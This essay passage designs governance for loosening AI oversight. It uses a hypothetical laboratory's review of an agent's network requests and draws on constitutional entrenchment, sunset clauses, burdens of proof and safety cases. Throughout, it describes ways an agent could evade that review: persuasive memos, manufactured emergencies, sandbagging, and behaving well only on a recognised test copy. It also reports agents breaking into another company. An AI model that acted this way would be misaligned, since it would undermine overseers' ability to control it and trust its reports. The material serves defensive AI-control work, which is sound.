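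Parts of the research probably do carry over. Most changes to the network review are small repairs, and an engineer who had to wait three weeks for each would save them up or stop reporting faults. Mundy likewise warns that people try to bypass a slow process, and that slowness also delays safety improvements. DORA itself recommends identifying high-risk changes early and examining them more closely than others. According to *Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes on *Accelerate*, the book found no significant link between performance and requiring approval only for high-risk changes. That suggests a laboratory could require outside approval to loosen its most important controls, and leave other changes to peer review and testing, without losing much speed.

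The strongest reason for the outside approver is that an engineer's colleagues may all have accepted the same memo. That reason is also missing from ordinary software work, where DORA respondents' colleagues were usually looking for mistakes that nobody wanted.

### Changing a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which safeguards its most capable models require, so changing the framework can loosen many controls at once. The rules on such changes mostly require the developer to explain a change, and very few let anyone outside the company block it.

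California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the justification can come after the change has taken effect. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that breaks its framework, but a developer can avoid the penalty by removing a rule before breaking it.

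Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to logging how and why they change their safety frameworks, and to giving the EU's AI Office the new text within five business days of confirming it. Changes don't need the office's approval. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model and fine one that fails to comply, but this power covers the model rather than the framework, and the Commission would first have to find a problem with the model.

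Illinois has turned to audits. An outside auditor can discover that a company is ignoring its own framework, a fact the company's justification might omit. But if the company has already loosened the framework, an auditor who only checks compliance will confirm that it follows the looser version.

AI companies' own procedures let them decide internally whether to change their safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews proposed changes and advises the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that whether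 it adopted its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's board likewise decided whether to make changes.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. A company should be able to tighten its rules quickly in response to new evidence like this. But a complete rewrite can weaken one safeguard while strengthening many others, and readers may miss the one that was weakened. To address this, OpenAI could list every requirement that the new version weakens or removes and justify each change separately.

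Requiring a company to publish its reasons for a change gives critics something to examine, and the company may drop a change it can't defend. The requirement offers much less protection against a persuasive argument, because leaders who have accepted the argument can publish it in good faith as their explanation, and it may convince the public too.

Lawmakers could adapt the nuclear rule to give someone outside the company the power to stop a bad change. A company could tighten or clarify its framework on its own, but would need a regulator's approval before raising a danger threshold, weakening a required safeguard or changing how it tests its models. The drawback is that the company would have to wait even when its change was justified. Anthropic, for example, might have had to stop work or break its framework until a regulator agreed to relax the security requirements Anthropic thought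 it couldn't meet in time. The regulator would also need staff who understood the models well enough to judge the request, and they would get most of their information from the company making the request.

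## Constitutional entrenchment and supermajorities

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, and most written constitutions do it. A regulator's veto would entrench a company's safety framework by making it harder to loosen. In the network review, the laboratory's board of nine might require staff to review the agent's outside requests and require seven votes to repeal this rule, although five are enough for any other decision.

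As with the waiting period, the same protection must cover the requirement itself, or five members could simply abolish it.

### Ways to make a rule harder to change

The simplest form of entrenchment is a supermajority, a required share of votes larger than half. To amend Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, supporters need two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. The timing of a vote can weaken this protection. In the February 2025 election, parties likely to oppose more borrowing for defence won over a third of the seats in the new Bundestag. In March, a week before the new members took over, the outgoing Bundestag voted to loosen the constitution's borrowing limits. A laboratory's board could similarly vote to end the network review just before two sceptical members join.

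A country can also require repeated votes. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice in the same words, with a general election in between, so voters can replace the people who passed it the first time.

Article V of the US Constitution requires separate bodies to agree to an amendment. Two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose one, or two-thirds of the state legislatures can call for a convention to propose one, though no such convention has ever been held. Three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must then ratify the amendment, so 13 states can block it even if all the others support it.

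The strictest form of entrenchment is an unamendable clause. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, the eternity clause, forbids amendments that affect human dignity, democracy, the division of the country into states, and a few other basic principles. The drafters had seen a supermajority requirement fail in 1933, when the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, passed with more than the required two-thirds. The Communist members were in prison or in hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber to intimidate the rest.

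An unamendable rule would be a poor way to protect the network review, because the laboratory would have to keep the review even after it had a much better filter. Such a rule could better suit a principle, such as that no AI system may approve changes to its own controls. But even a principle can become outdated, and nobody could then correct it by legal means.

### A board of nine

Suppose a wrong proposal convinces each of the nine members with probability 0.4, a right one convinces each with probability 0.7, and the members judge independently. If p is the chance of convincing one member and the rule requires m votes, the proposal passes with probability:

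P = Σₖ₌ₘ⁹ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ

C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. The last two columns of the table assume that the board votes on 100 proposals, half of them right. Approving a right one gains 1 unit, and approving a wrong one loses either 10 units or 1.

| Votes needed | Wrong proposal passes | Right proposal passes | Total if a false approval loses 10 | Total if it loses 1 |
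|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 90% | −88.2 | +31.7 |
| 6 | 10% | 73% | −13.2 | +31.5 |
| 7 | 2.5% | 46% | +10.6 | +21.9 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 20% | +7.9 | +9.6 |
| 9 | 0.03% | 4% | +1.9 | +2.0 |

Raising the requirement from five votes to seven stops about nine in ten of the wrong proposals that would have passed, but also about half of the right ones. The higher requirement is worth it if approving a wrong proposal does ten times as much harm as approving a right one does good. If the harm and the good are equal, the board should keep the simple majority. So a laboratory should entrench only the controls whose loss would do serious damage.

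These figures assume that members decide independently. If they all read the same memo and either all accept it or all reject it, a wrong proposal passes 40 per cent of the time and a right one 70 per cent, whether the rule requires five votes or nine. If they vote as a bloc half the time and independently the other half, a wrong proposal gets seven votes about 21 per cent of the time. If they vote as a bloc only one time in ten, the chance is still about 6 per cent, more than double the figure in the table. A high threshold therefore loses most of its value when an argument, or a respected chair, can win over the whole board at once.

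Two simple-majority votes can be more accurate than one vote with a higher threshold. If a second board of nine judged the same proposal independently, a wrong proposal would pass both votes about 7 per cent of the time (0.27²) and a right one about 81 per cent (0.90²). Both figures are better than those for a single vote requiring six of nine. But if the same nine people vote again a month later without learning anything new, they will probably vote as they did before.

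As with vetoes and delays, the stricter rule should apply only to loosening. Otherwise, three members could block a new filter.

### How long constitutions last

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and estimated a typical lifespan of about 19 years. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, probably because people who can't amend a constitution will eventually replace it. Constitutions that went into more detail or included more groups in the bargain also tended to last longer.

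The American constitution is an exception, since it is very old and very hard to amend. The comparison also can't prove that flexibility makes a constitution last, because a peaceful country may find it easy both to agree on amendments and to keep its constitution. A bad constitution can also last a long time. Still, a laboratory faces a similar danger. If nobody can adjust the rule on the network review when it causes trouble, the staff may press the board to replace the whole safety policy, and the replacement could remove other controls too. The board could reduce this pressure by letting engineers make small repairs to the review without a vote.

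In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Ginsburg and Melton argue that researchers' measures of how hard constitutions are to amend are unreliable, and that "amendment culture", a country's shared attitudes to changing its constitution, is a better guide. They estimated amendment culture from how often a country had amended its previous constitution, and found that this predicted the rate of amendment better than the formal rules did. Germany, for example, has amended the Basic Law more than 60 times since 1949, while the United States has amended its constitution 27 times in more than two centuries.

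Besides attitudes, past amendments may reflect factors such as how much detail a country puts in its constitution or how often its parties cooperate. The study also measures only how many amendments countries pass, so it cannot show whether a threshold would have stopped a particular bad one. Still, it is a good reason not to rely only on the number of votes required. If a laboratory's board routinely waives its safety rules by nine votes to none, requiring seven votes will make little difference. The laboratory could record how often its board loosens entrenched rules and by what margin, and treat a series of unanimous votes as a warning.

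### Changing the meaning instead of the text

When people can't amend a rule, they may reinterpret it. Japan's constitution, which took effect in 1947, can change only if two-thirds of the members of each chamber and a majority of voters in a referendum agree. Article 9 renounces war, and for decades the government's lawyers held that it barred Japan from using force to defend an ally under attack.

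Shinzo Abe, who became prime minister for the second time in 2012, first proposed making Japan's constitution easier to amend, but he dropped the idea after strong opposition. In 2013 he chose a diplomat who favoured a broader reading of Article 9 to head the government's legal office. The following year, his cabinet announced that Japan could defend an ally in limited circumstances, without any change to the text of Article 9.

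Judges can also make a constitution harder to change than its drafters did. India's constitution had no unamendable clause, but in 1973 its Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to six that parliament could not amend away the constitution's "basic structure". Judges have since decided what belongs to that structure. In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court decides what the eternity clause forbids. In 1970 it allowed an amendment that let the state tap telephones without telling the people concerned or letting them go to court. Three judges dissented because they thought the clause forbade the amendment.

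Making a rule harder to amend gives its interpreters more power, because others can't easily overrule them by changing the text. Suppose the laboratory's rule requires staff to review "every request", and the agent proposes bundling 500 requests into one file for a reviewer to approve as a whole. If the head of research decides what counts as a request, the agent needs to convince only that person, and the seven-vote rule for amendments never applies.

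The laboratory could let an outside evaluator settle such questions, and require seven votes for any new interpretation that would let something through unreviewed. While people disagree, the stricter reading should apply. This would sometimes enforce a meaning nobody intended. For example, a strict reader might count each packet of data as a separate request and halt the agent's work. The board therefore needs to record the rule's purpose as well as its wording.

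### Whether earlier people may bind later ones

Entrenchment lets a minority prevail. Under the seven-vote rule, three members who want to keep the network review defeat six who want to end it, even if all nine are equally well informed. Political theorists have long disputed whether the people who write a constitution may bind their successors this way.

In his 1988 essay *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Stephen Holmes defends constitutions as a form of precommitment and argues that fixed rules can expand what later generations can do. A people that inherits a settled way to hold elections doesn't have to negotiate one before deciding anything else. And if the constitution protects critics of the government, later majorities are more likely to discover their mistakes. The laboratory's board would benefit similarly, because it would not have to argue, each time the agent sends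 a memo, about who may end the review.

Jeremy Waldron thinks it is a mistake to compare constitutional entrenchment to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he imagines Bridget, who settles on a religious belief after struggling with the question, locks up her theology books, and gives a friend the key with instructions not to return it. Later she has doubts and asks for the key. She is thinking, whereas Ulysses was under a spell, so a friend who refuses her is taking sides between two of her own considered views. Waldron argues that disputes about rights are usually like this because people disagree in good faith. Those who entrench one view are therefore giving their side a lasting advantage in the argument, and can't claim to be protecting everyone from madness. He adds that a constitution, unlike a rope, usually depends on judges to enforce it, and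 they use their own judgement.

Jon Elster helped make Ulysses the standard comparison, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he largely withdrew it for constitutions. He came to think that framers mostly bind other people, such as political rivals and later generations. Framers also often write during a revolution or after a war, when emotions are high, so there is no reason to assume that they are more sober than later generations.

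Waldron's objection is the hardest of these for a laboratory to answer, because an overseer convinced by the memo is much more like Bridget than Ulysses. But part of his case rests on citizens' equal right to a say in the laws they live under. Members of a laboratory's board have no comparable right to loosen a control on an AI system, since they hold their votes to look after other people's interests. The seven-vote rule is also based on an estimate of which mistake does more harm, which is a better reason than wanting one side to win. His objection regains its force if the members disagree about that estimate. If six of them sincerely believe that the review does more damage than it prevents, the rule favours the three who disagree.

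Elster's doubts are easier to deal with. A board that entrenches the review rule in the week after a leak may be overreacting, so it could first adopt the rule by ordinary vote and entrench it only after a few calmer months. It could also ask people to accept the rule before they join the board, so that they would be bound by their own promise. But people who think the review is pointless might then never join, and the board would lose critics it needs.

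### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The two best-known examples of entrenchment at AI companies protect the power to choose directors, not any particular safeguard. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have experience in areas such as AI safety and national security and who are meant to be insulated from any financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

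Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned public offering, states that the trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The share gives the trust no vote on most other matters and no part of the profits. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust can't manage the company or set its strategy. The trust also has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to remove an important safeguard, they could advise against it and replace directors, but they could not veto the decision.

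In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust a say over outside reviews of the company's risk reports and committed to brief the trustees regularly. These changes make it harder for the company's leaders to control everything the trustees hear, but the board can still change the safety policy without the trust's consent.

The trust's majority on the board is also less secure than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that shortly before the filing, the trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one empty since May. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking any tie, so the trust had given up its majority without any change to the rules.

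Under the new structure, the trust directly elects three directors and other shareholders elect three, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. The founders will also hold a share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three shareholder-elected directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can decide. If the trustees wanted a seventh director who would resist loosening a safeguard and the founders disagreed, the founders could use the committee to withhold consent until the trustees nominated someone they preferred.

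Shareholders may also be able to change the trust. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a supermajority of stockholders acts as a check on the trustees, and the required supermajority grows over time because commitment becomes more necessary as the technology becomes more powerful. This is sensible for a company that expects to learn most in its early years. But the critical post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* notes that a large enough supermajority could act without the trustees' consent. Another post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that an earlier charter also required the agreement of at least 75 per cent of the board. On a board of seven, that means six votes, so any two directors could have blocked the change.

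According to loops, Anthropic's charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust as of early October 2026. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholder. Any way to dissolve the trust without its consent was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, so outsiders could not tell how firmly the company had entrenched the trust. Companies should publish the terms on which they can undo a commitment if they want credit for making it.

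The new filing adds another way to overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can do so together. The employees would vote through a new class of shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

There is a good case for some way to override the trustees, because five people who choose their own successors could also accept a bad argument, and nobody could otherwise correct them. Requiring two groups to agree is better than leaving the override to the founders alone. But the founders and employees work for the same company, hear the same arguments, and would see the same research held up by a pause, so they are likely to be convinced together. Tying votes to charitable pledges reduces the employees' personal stake in the decision, though people who have promised stock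 to a cause still want the stock to be worth a lot. An override that also needed the agreement of someone outside Anthropic would be much harder to win with one persuasive argument.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 per cent of a new for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, investigated the plan and obtained changes before agreeing not to oppose it.

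One result is that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop the company from releasing a model, a power that Anthropic's trust lacks. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. An executive who wanted to release a model without a required safeguard would therefore need to convince the committee as well as the company's leaders.

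But when the new structure began, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. If an argument convinces the company's board that a safeguard is unnecessary, it has already convinced most of the people who would have to stop the company. The arrangement would protect much better against a persuasive argument if most members of the safety committee did not sit on the company's board.

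Under its agreement with the states, OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes. The attorney general can also go to court if the foundation neglects its charitable purpose. This makes it harder for OpenAI to abolish the committee quietly. It helps less if the committee stays but takes a looser view of which risks justify stopping a release, because no governance rule would have changed and OpenAI might have nothing to report.

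## Overrides, expiry dates and the burden of proof

A laboratory that makes its network review very hard to end may be stuck with it long after a better filter has made it pointless. Requiring seven of nine votes, a two-week wait and an outsider's consent slows good proposals along with bad ones. The laboratory can let the rule give way to a correct argument in three ways. Overrides suspend the rule for a few hours in an emergency. Expiry dates end any loosening of the rule unless people renew it. A burden of proof specifies in advance what people must show to get a change approved.

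### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospitals restrict who can open a patient's record, but they can't predict everyone who will need to. A patient might collapse on a ward where the staff don't have permission to look up the patient's allergies. Many record systems therefore offer emergency access, known as "breaking the glass" after the panel over a fire alarm. In a well-designed system, staff can open the record without asking anyone. The software logs who opened it and why, the access ends after a set time, and someone else later checks whether the reason was good.

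These protections weaken if staff use the emergency route every day. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital system that relied heavily on exceptions, and found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. This doesn't prove that anyone was snooping, because staff may have needed the exceptions to treat their patients if the ordinary permissions didn't fit how the hospital worked.

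But routine use makes snooping much harder to find. If staff break the glass 20 times a month and each check takes 15 minutes, one person can check every case in five hours. At 20,000 times a month, the checks would take 5,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 30 people. Swedish care providers must systematically review their access logs, according to *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, a checklist from the country's data protection authority, IMY. Software can do some of this work by matching each access to an appointment or admission, so that people examine only the unexplained cases.

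### An override for the network review

An override for the network review needs narrow grounds. The laboratory might allow one only if an attack or failure is under way, reviewers can't approve the necessary requests in time, and no tighter restriction, such as disconnecting the affected servers, would prevent the damage. The grounds also have to stay narrow. Anthropic had an exception for an "extreme emergency" and widened it a year later to cover a competitor's weaker safeguards.

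The software should restore the review automatically, perhaps after four hours. If an engineer has to remember to do it, the override may last as long as everyone is busy. The override should also cover only the machines involved in the emergency, because the agent could send about 170 requests in four hours and a single one could leak a secret.

Someone outside the research group should then examine a copy of the log that the agent can't edit and check whether the agent caused or exaggerated the emergency. An engineer who made an honest mistake should not be punished, or the next engineer may hesitate when servers really are failing.

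The laboratory should also count its overrides and redesign the review if there are more than a few in a quarter. At the Norwegian hospital, the number of exceptions was a sign that the ordinary rules needed work. The remedy for the network review might be an extra reviewer at night. It should not be a permanent override, because an agent could then get rid of the review by producing a series of emergencies and citing the count as proof that the rule doesn't work.

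### Safeguards that expire and loosenings that expire

A sunset clause makes a rule or permission lapse on a set date unless someone renews it. If nobody acted, a sunset on the network review would end the review, while a sunset on a decision to loosen the review would restore it in full.

Two American laws show how expiry dates work differently for restrictions and for exceptions to them. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Despite proposals to make the ban permanent, Congress did not renew it, and the restriction lapsed in 2004. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 loosened limits on government surveillance after the September 11 attacks, and many of its new powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, which would have restored the old limits if Congress had done nothing. Congress extended the powers for three months, then renewed most of them in March 2006, after what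 Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, calls a particularly intense debate. It extended a few of them several more times before they lapsed in 2020.

Gersen argues that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens by default, but that the default matters a great deal because passing a law takes effort. He traces the case for expiry dates to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the two-year limit on army funding in the US Constitution. Hamilton expected the limit to make Congress regularly reconsider the army and vote in public, giving opponents a chance to raise the alarm. Gersen adds that deciding in stages lets lawmakers use new information and gives short-term biases time to fade. He therefore favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks.

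The benefit of an expiry date on a loosening of the network review depends on how carefully people handle renewals. If each approval lasts three months and overseers renew a wrong one half the time, the mistaken loosening will stay in place for six months on average, since 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6. If they renew it 90 per cent of the time out of habit, it will stay in place for 30 months on average.

The record suggests that renewing out of habit is a danger. In the 1970s many American states set expiry dates for their regulatory agencies, to force legislators to review them. The reviews took a lot of work and soon fell out of favour. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought they had abolished only trivial regulations that would probably have gone anyway. Kysar (2011) doubts that sunsets generally give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Quandt is more positive. His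 *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study he co-wrote, which associates state sunset laws with economic gains, most consistently when the laws apply to agencies. But he concludes that they work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal requires an active choice, and that otherwise they become "symbolic deadlines".

These findings fit together fairly well, because an expiry date alone doesn't produce any information. The laboratory has to require new test results for each renewal and let the loosening lapse if nobody supplies them.

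People must also be able to accept the rules that return when a loosening expires. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return, not on the temporary policy itself. If the laboratory reassigned its network reviewers the day after a loosening, an expiry three months later would stop the agent's work, and the board would almost have to renew the loosening. The laboratory should therefore keep enough trained reviewers to restart the full review.

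An override can keep affecting what people do after it expires. *After the sunset* argues that this happens with temporary laws. Similarly, engineers who built tools around unreviewed traffic during an override may keep using them, so someone should check that review has resumed.

An expiry date can also make a bad loosening of oversight easier to approve. Gersen thinks a temporary law is almost certainly easier to pass at first than a permanent one, and a memo that proposes loosening oversight "only for three months" is persuasive in the same way. But the agent could leak a secret on the first day. Gersen also points out that opponents have less reason to fight for early repeal when a law will soon end by itself. Reviewers who notice something odd in the second month might likewise wait for the loosening to expire. A temporary loosening therefore needs strong evidence from the start, and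 anyone should be able to end it early.

The review itself should have no expiry date. If a busy board had even a 2 per cent chance each year of forgetting to renew it, the chance of losing it within ten years would be 18 per cent. The board can still get the benefit Hamilton described by setting a date on which it must reconsider the review and publish its vote. If the board fails to do so, the review continues.

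### Who must show what

A burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In the network review, it should fall on whoever wants to loosen the review, whether that is the agent, a researcher or the head of research. If they can't present enough evidence, the review continues. Tightening it should require much less evidence, just as it requires fewer approvals and no delay.

OpenAI adopted a burden of this kind in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that monitoring software alerts the company's safety, security and research teams to likely violations of critical security boundaries. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A persuasive but inconclusive explanation is therefore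 not enough to keep the activity going.

The standard of proof is how sure the overseers must be, and like the 91 per cent threshold, it should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Turning such a percentage into an observable result helps, such as requiring reviewers to catch 95 of 100 planted requests. People can check that by counting, whereas a rule that the board must be 91 per cent sure encourages them to write another memo arguing their case.

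### Evidence from someone other than the agent

A system that would benefit from looser oversight should not supply the evidence for it. If only 5 per cent of wrong proposals pass a test, a pass can raise a proposal's chance of being right from 50 per cent to 95 per cent, as in the earlier example. If the system can influence the test so that half of the wrong proposals pass, a pass raises the chance only to 66 per cent, but the board would see the same report.

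In 2024, Anthropic published hypothetical examples in which a model might deliberately do badly in tests of its dangerous abilities or undermine the monitoring of its behaviour. A poor score would then be weak evidence that the model lacked those abilities, unless separate evidence showed that it was trying to do well.

Companies can also benefit. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds, starting by showing that people can reliably monitor the models (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to a TechCrunch report summarised in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*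 (2026), OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. So a company could honestly report that its model was below a threshold when a better measure would have put it above.

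The laboratory should also choose the tests before anyone knows the results. If the research group can try ten independent measures and report the best, a wrong proposal with a 5 per cent chance of passing each has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one. If the proposal had a 50 per cent chance of being right beforehand, a pass would then raise that to only about 71 per cent. The group needn't be dishonest to select results this way, because people who already believe the memo will naturally prefer the measure that agrees with it.

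Nobody can write a test in advance for a failure they haven't imagined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained to work on tasks for long periods, that failed during internal use in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. The network rule should likewise let people add a test after a new kind of failure, but not drop one because the agent has failed it. To stop opponents from adding tests forever, the laboratory could require each new test to address an observed or demonstrated failure.

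### Safety cases

A safety case puts the claims and the evidence in one document. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define one as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The table shows these parts for a proposal to stop reviewing half of the agent's requests to ten named machines.

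| Part | In the network review |
|---|---|
| Objective | The unreviewed traffic carries no more than one bad request every 50 days |
| Argument | The agent very rarely sends a bad request, even when nobody is checking |
| Evidence | A long run of clean requests on a copy of the network |
| Scope | This version of the agent, the ten named machines and the next 90 days |

Setting out the parts separately would have exposed the gap in the agent's original memo, whose evidence came only from reviewed traffic.

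A safety case is still an argument, and a capable agent could help write a very convincing one. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that asking people to argue for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. It also quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Working on them led him to the problem of failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.

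On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a leading model learns from rewards for its actions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the later use of a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

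The procedure for reviewing the case matters as much as the case itself. According to 卜淑情's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another team member must write a dissent that looks for holes in the case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone finds a new problem that may invalidate the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

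The dissent is a good safeguard against motivated reasoning, and the plan for pausing keeps the burden of proof on the training team after the run has started. But the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI, so a case passes if it convinces the company's leaders. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He thinks completing OpenAI's full list would be a great improvement but would still not show that training a sufficiently advanced system was safe. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether these are rigorous until they can read some that failed.

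### Standards that nothing can meet

If Mowshowitz is right, an honest developer of a very advanced system might never meet its burden of proof. That may be the correct result if nobody knows how to make the system safe. For an ordinary control, though, an impossible standard is in effect a ban, even if it is presented as a test. No number of clean requests could prove that the agent will never send a bad one. Even showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in a million requests is bad would take about 3 million clean requests, or more than eight years at 1,000 a day.

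Before it adopts a standard, the laboratory can check for this fault by replacing the agent with a simple program that only fetches the same public page, then running the test. If that program can't pass, no agent can. The laboratory should also test a program that occasionally sends a bad request. That program ought to fail.

### True claims that only the AI can verify

The agent might be right about something that no person can check directly. Suppose it correctly claims that the review software will corrupt files on some of the laboratory's 100 servers, through an interaction too complicated for any engineer to follow. The engineers may still be able to test the claim's predictions. The agent could name, in a sealed message, the ten servers that will have corrupted files by the end of the month. The chance of picking the right ten by luck is about one in 17 trillion. The engineers would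 have to keep the agent away from the servers in the meantime, or it could corrupt the files itself. For a mathematical claim, the agent could supply a formal proof that a small, trusted program checks line by line.

Predictions don't help verify an agent's claims about itself, because the agent can make the predictions come true. If it says that delays are slowly making it dangerous, it can misbehave when it predicted it would. The overseers can safely respond by pausing the agent, which tightens oversight and doesn't require them to verify the claim.

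Some true claims will have no prediction that people can check, no formal proof and no tightening that would help. Under the rule, the laboratory will wrongly refuse these claims and bear the loss. If it loosened the rule for them, a dishonest agent would describe its own proposals as impossible to check. It is better to keep a list of refused claims and reconsider them as the tools for checking improve. This would also give an honest agent a reason to work on making its claims easier to check instead of more persuasive.

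### A sample revision clause

The laboratory could put these ideas into its network-review rule as follows, with the words of the rule in italics.

1. *Staff review every request that the agent sends to an outside machine, by any route, unless the board has loosened this rule under the terms below.* The review continues if everyone forgets about it, and the agent can't avoid it by using a shared folder.
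2. *Whoever proposes a loosening must show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the unreviewed traffic would carry no more than one bad request every 50 days.* The burden is the same whoever makes the proposal. The board chooses the 50 days beforehand by estimating how much damage a bad request could do.
3. *The agent must send 150 test requests, all of them clean, for each daily request that would go unreviewed. The security team sets and scores the test on a copy of the network that has no visible review and no real secrets.* Neither the agent nor the research group can choose a more favourable measure.
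4. *Seven of the nine board members and an outside evaluator must approve, at least two weeks after receiving the results. Anyone who refuses after the agent has passed must identify a fault in the evidence.* A memo has to get past people with different interests, but they can't keep raising the standard for a proposal they dislike.
5. *A loosening lapses after 90 days, or when the laboratory changes the agent, unless the same people renew it on new results.* The old results may not apply to a new version.
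6. *During an attack or failure that no tightening can contain, an engineer and a security officer may together let requests to named machines through for four hours. The outside evaluator examines the log within two working days.* The laboratory can act quickly, but one persuaded engineer can't.
7. *After three overrides in a quarter, the security team redesigns the review. The redesign may loosen it only under this clause.* Repeated emergencies lead to repairs and not to a permanent exception.
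8. *Anyone may tighten the review at once. Weakening this clause takes the same approvals and the same wait as loosening the review.* The agent gains nothing by attacking the clause first.

The figure of 150 comes from a standard approximation. If the agent sends n test requests and all are clean, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of bad requests is below about 3/n. For u unreviewed requests a day to include no more than one bad request in 50 days, the rate must be below 1/(50u), so n must be 150u. Skipping review for half of the 400 daily requests to the ten named machines would need 30,000 clean test requests, and ending review for all 1,000 daily requests would need 150,000. The proposer needs more evidence to remove more review, but both numbers of tests are feasible.

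Some good agents will fail the test. An agent ten times safer than the limit would still have a 26 per cent chance of failing by sending at least one bad request. Making the test about 60 per cent longer and allowing one bad request would give the same confidence and cut that chance to about 8 per cent.

The weakest part of the clause is the copy of the network. An agent that recognises the copy could behave well on it and differently on the real network, and 150,000 clean requests would not reveal the difference. The security team could replay real traffic to make the copy more convincing. It could also check whether the agent's records show that it suspected a test, in which case the results should not count.
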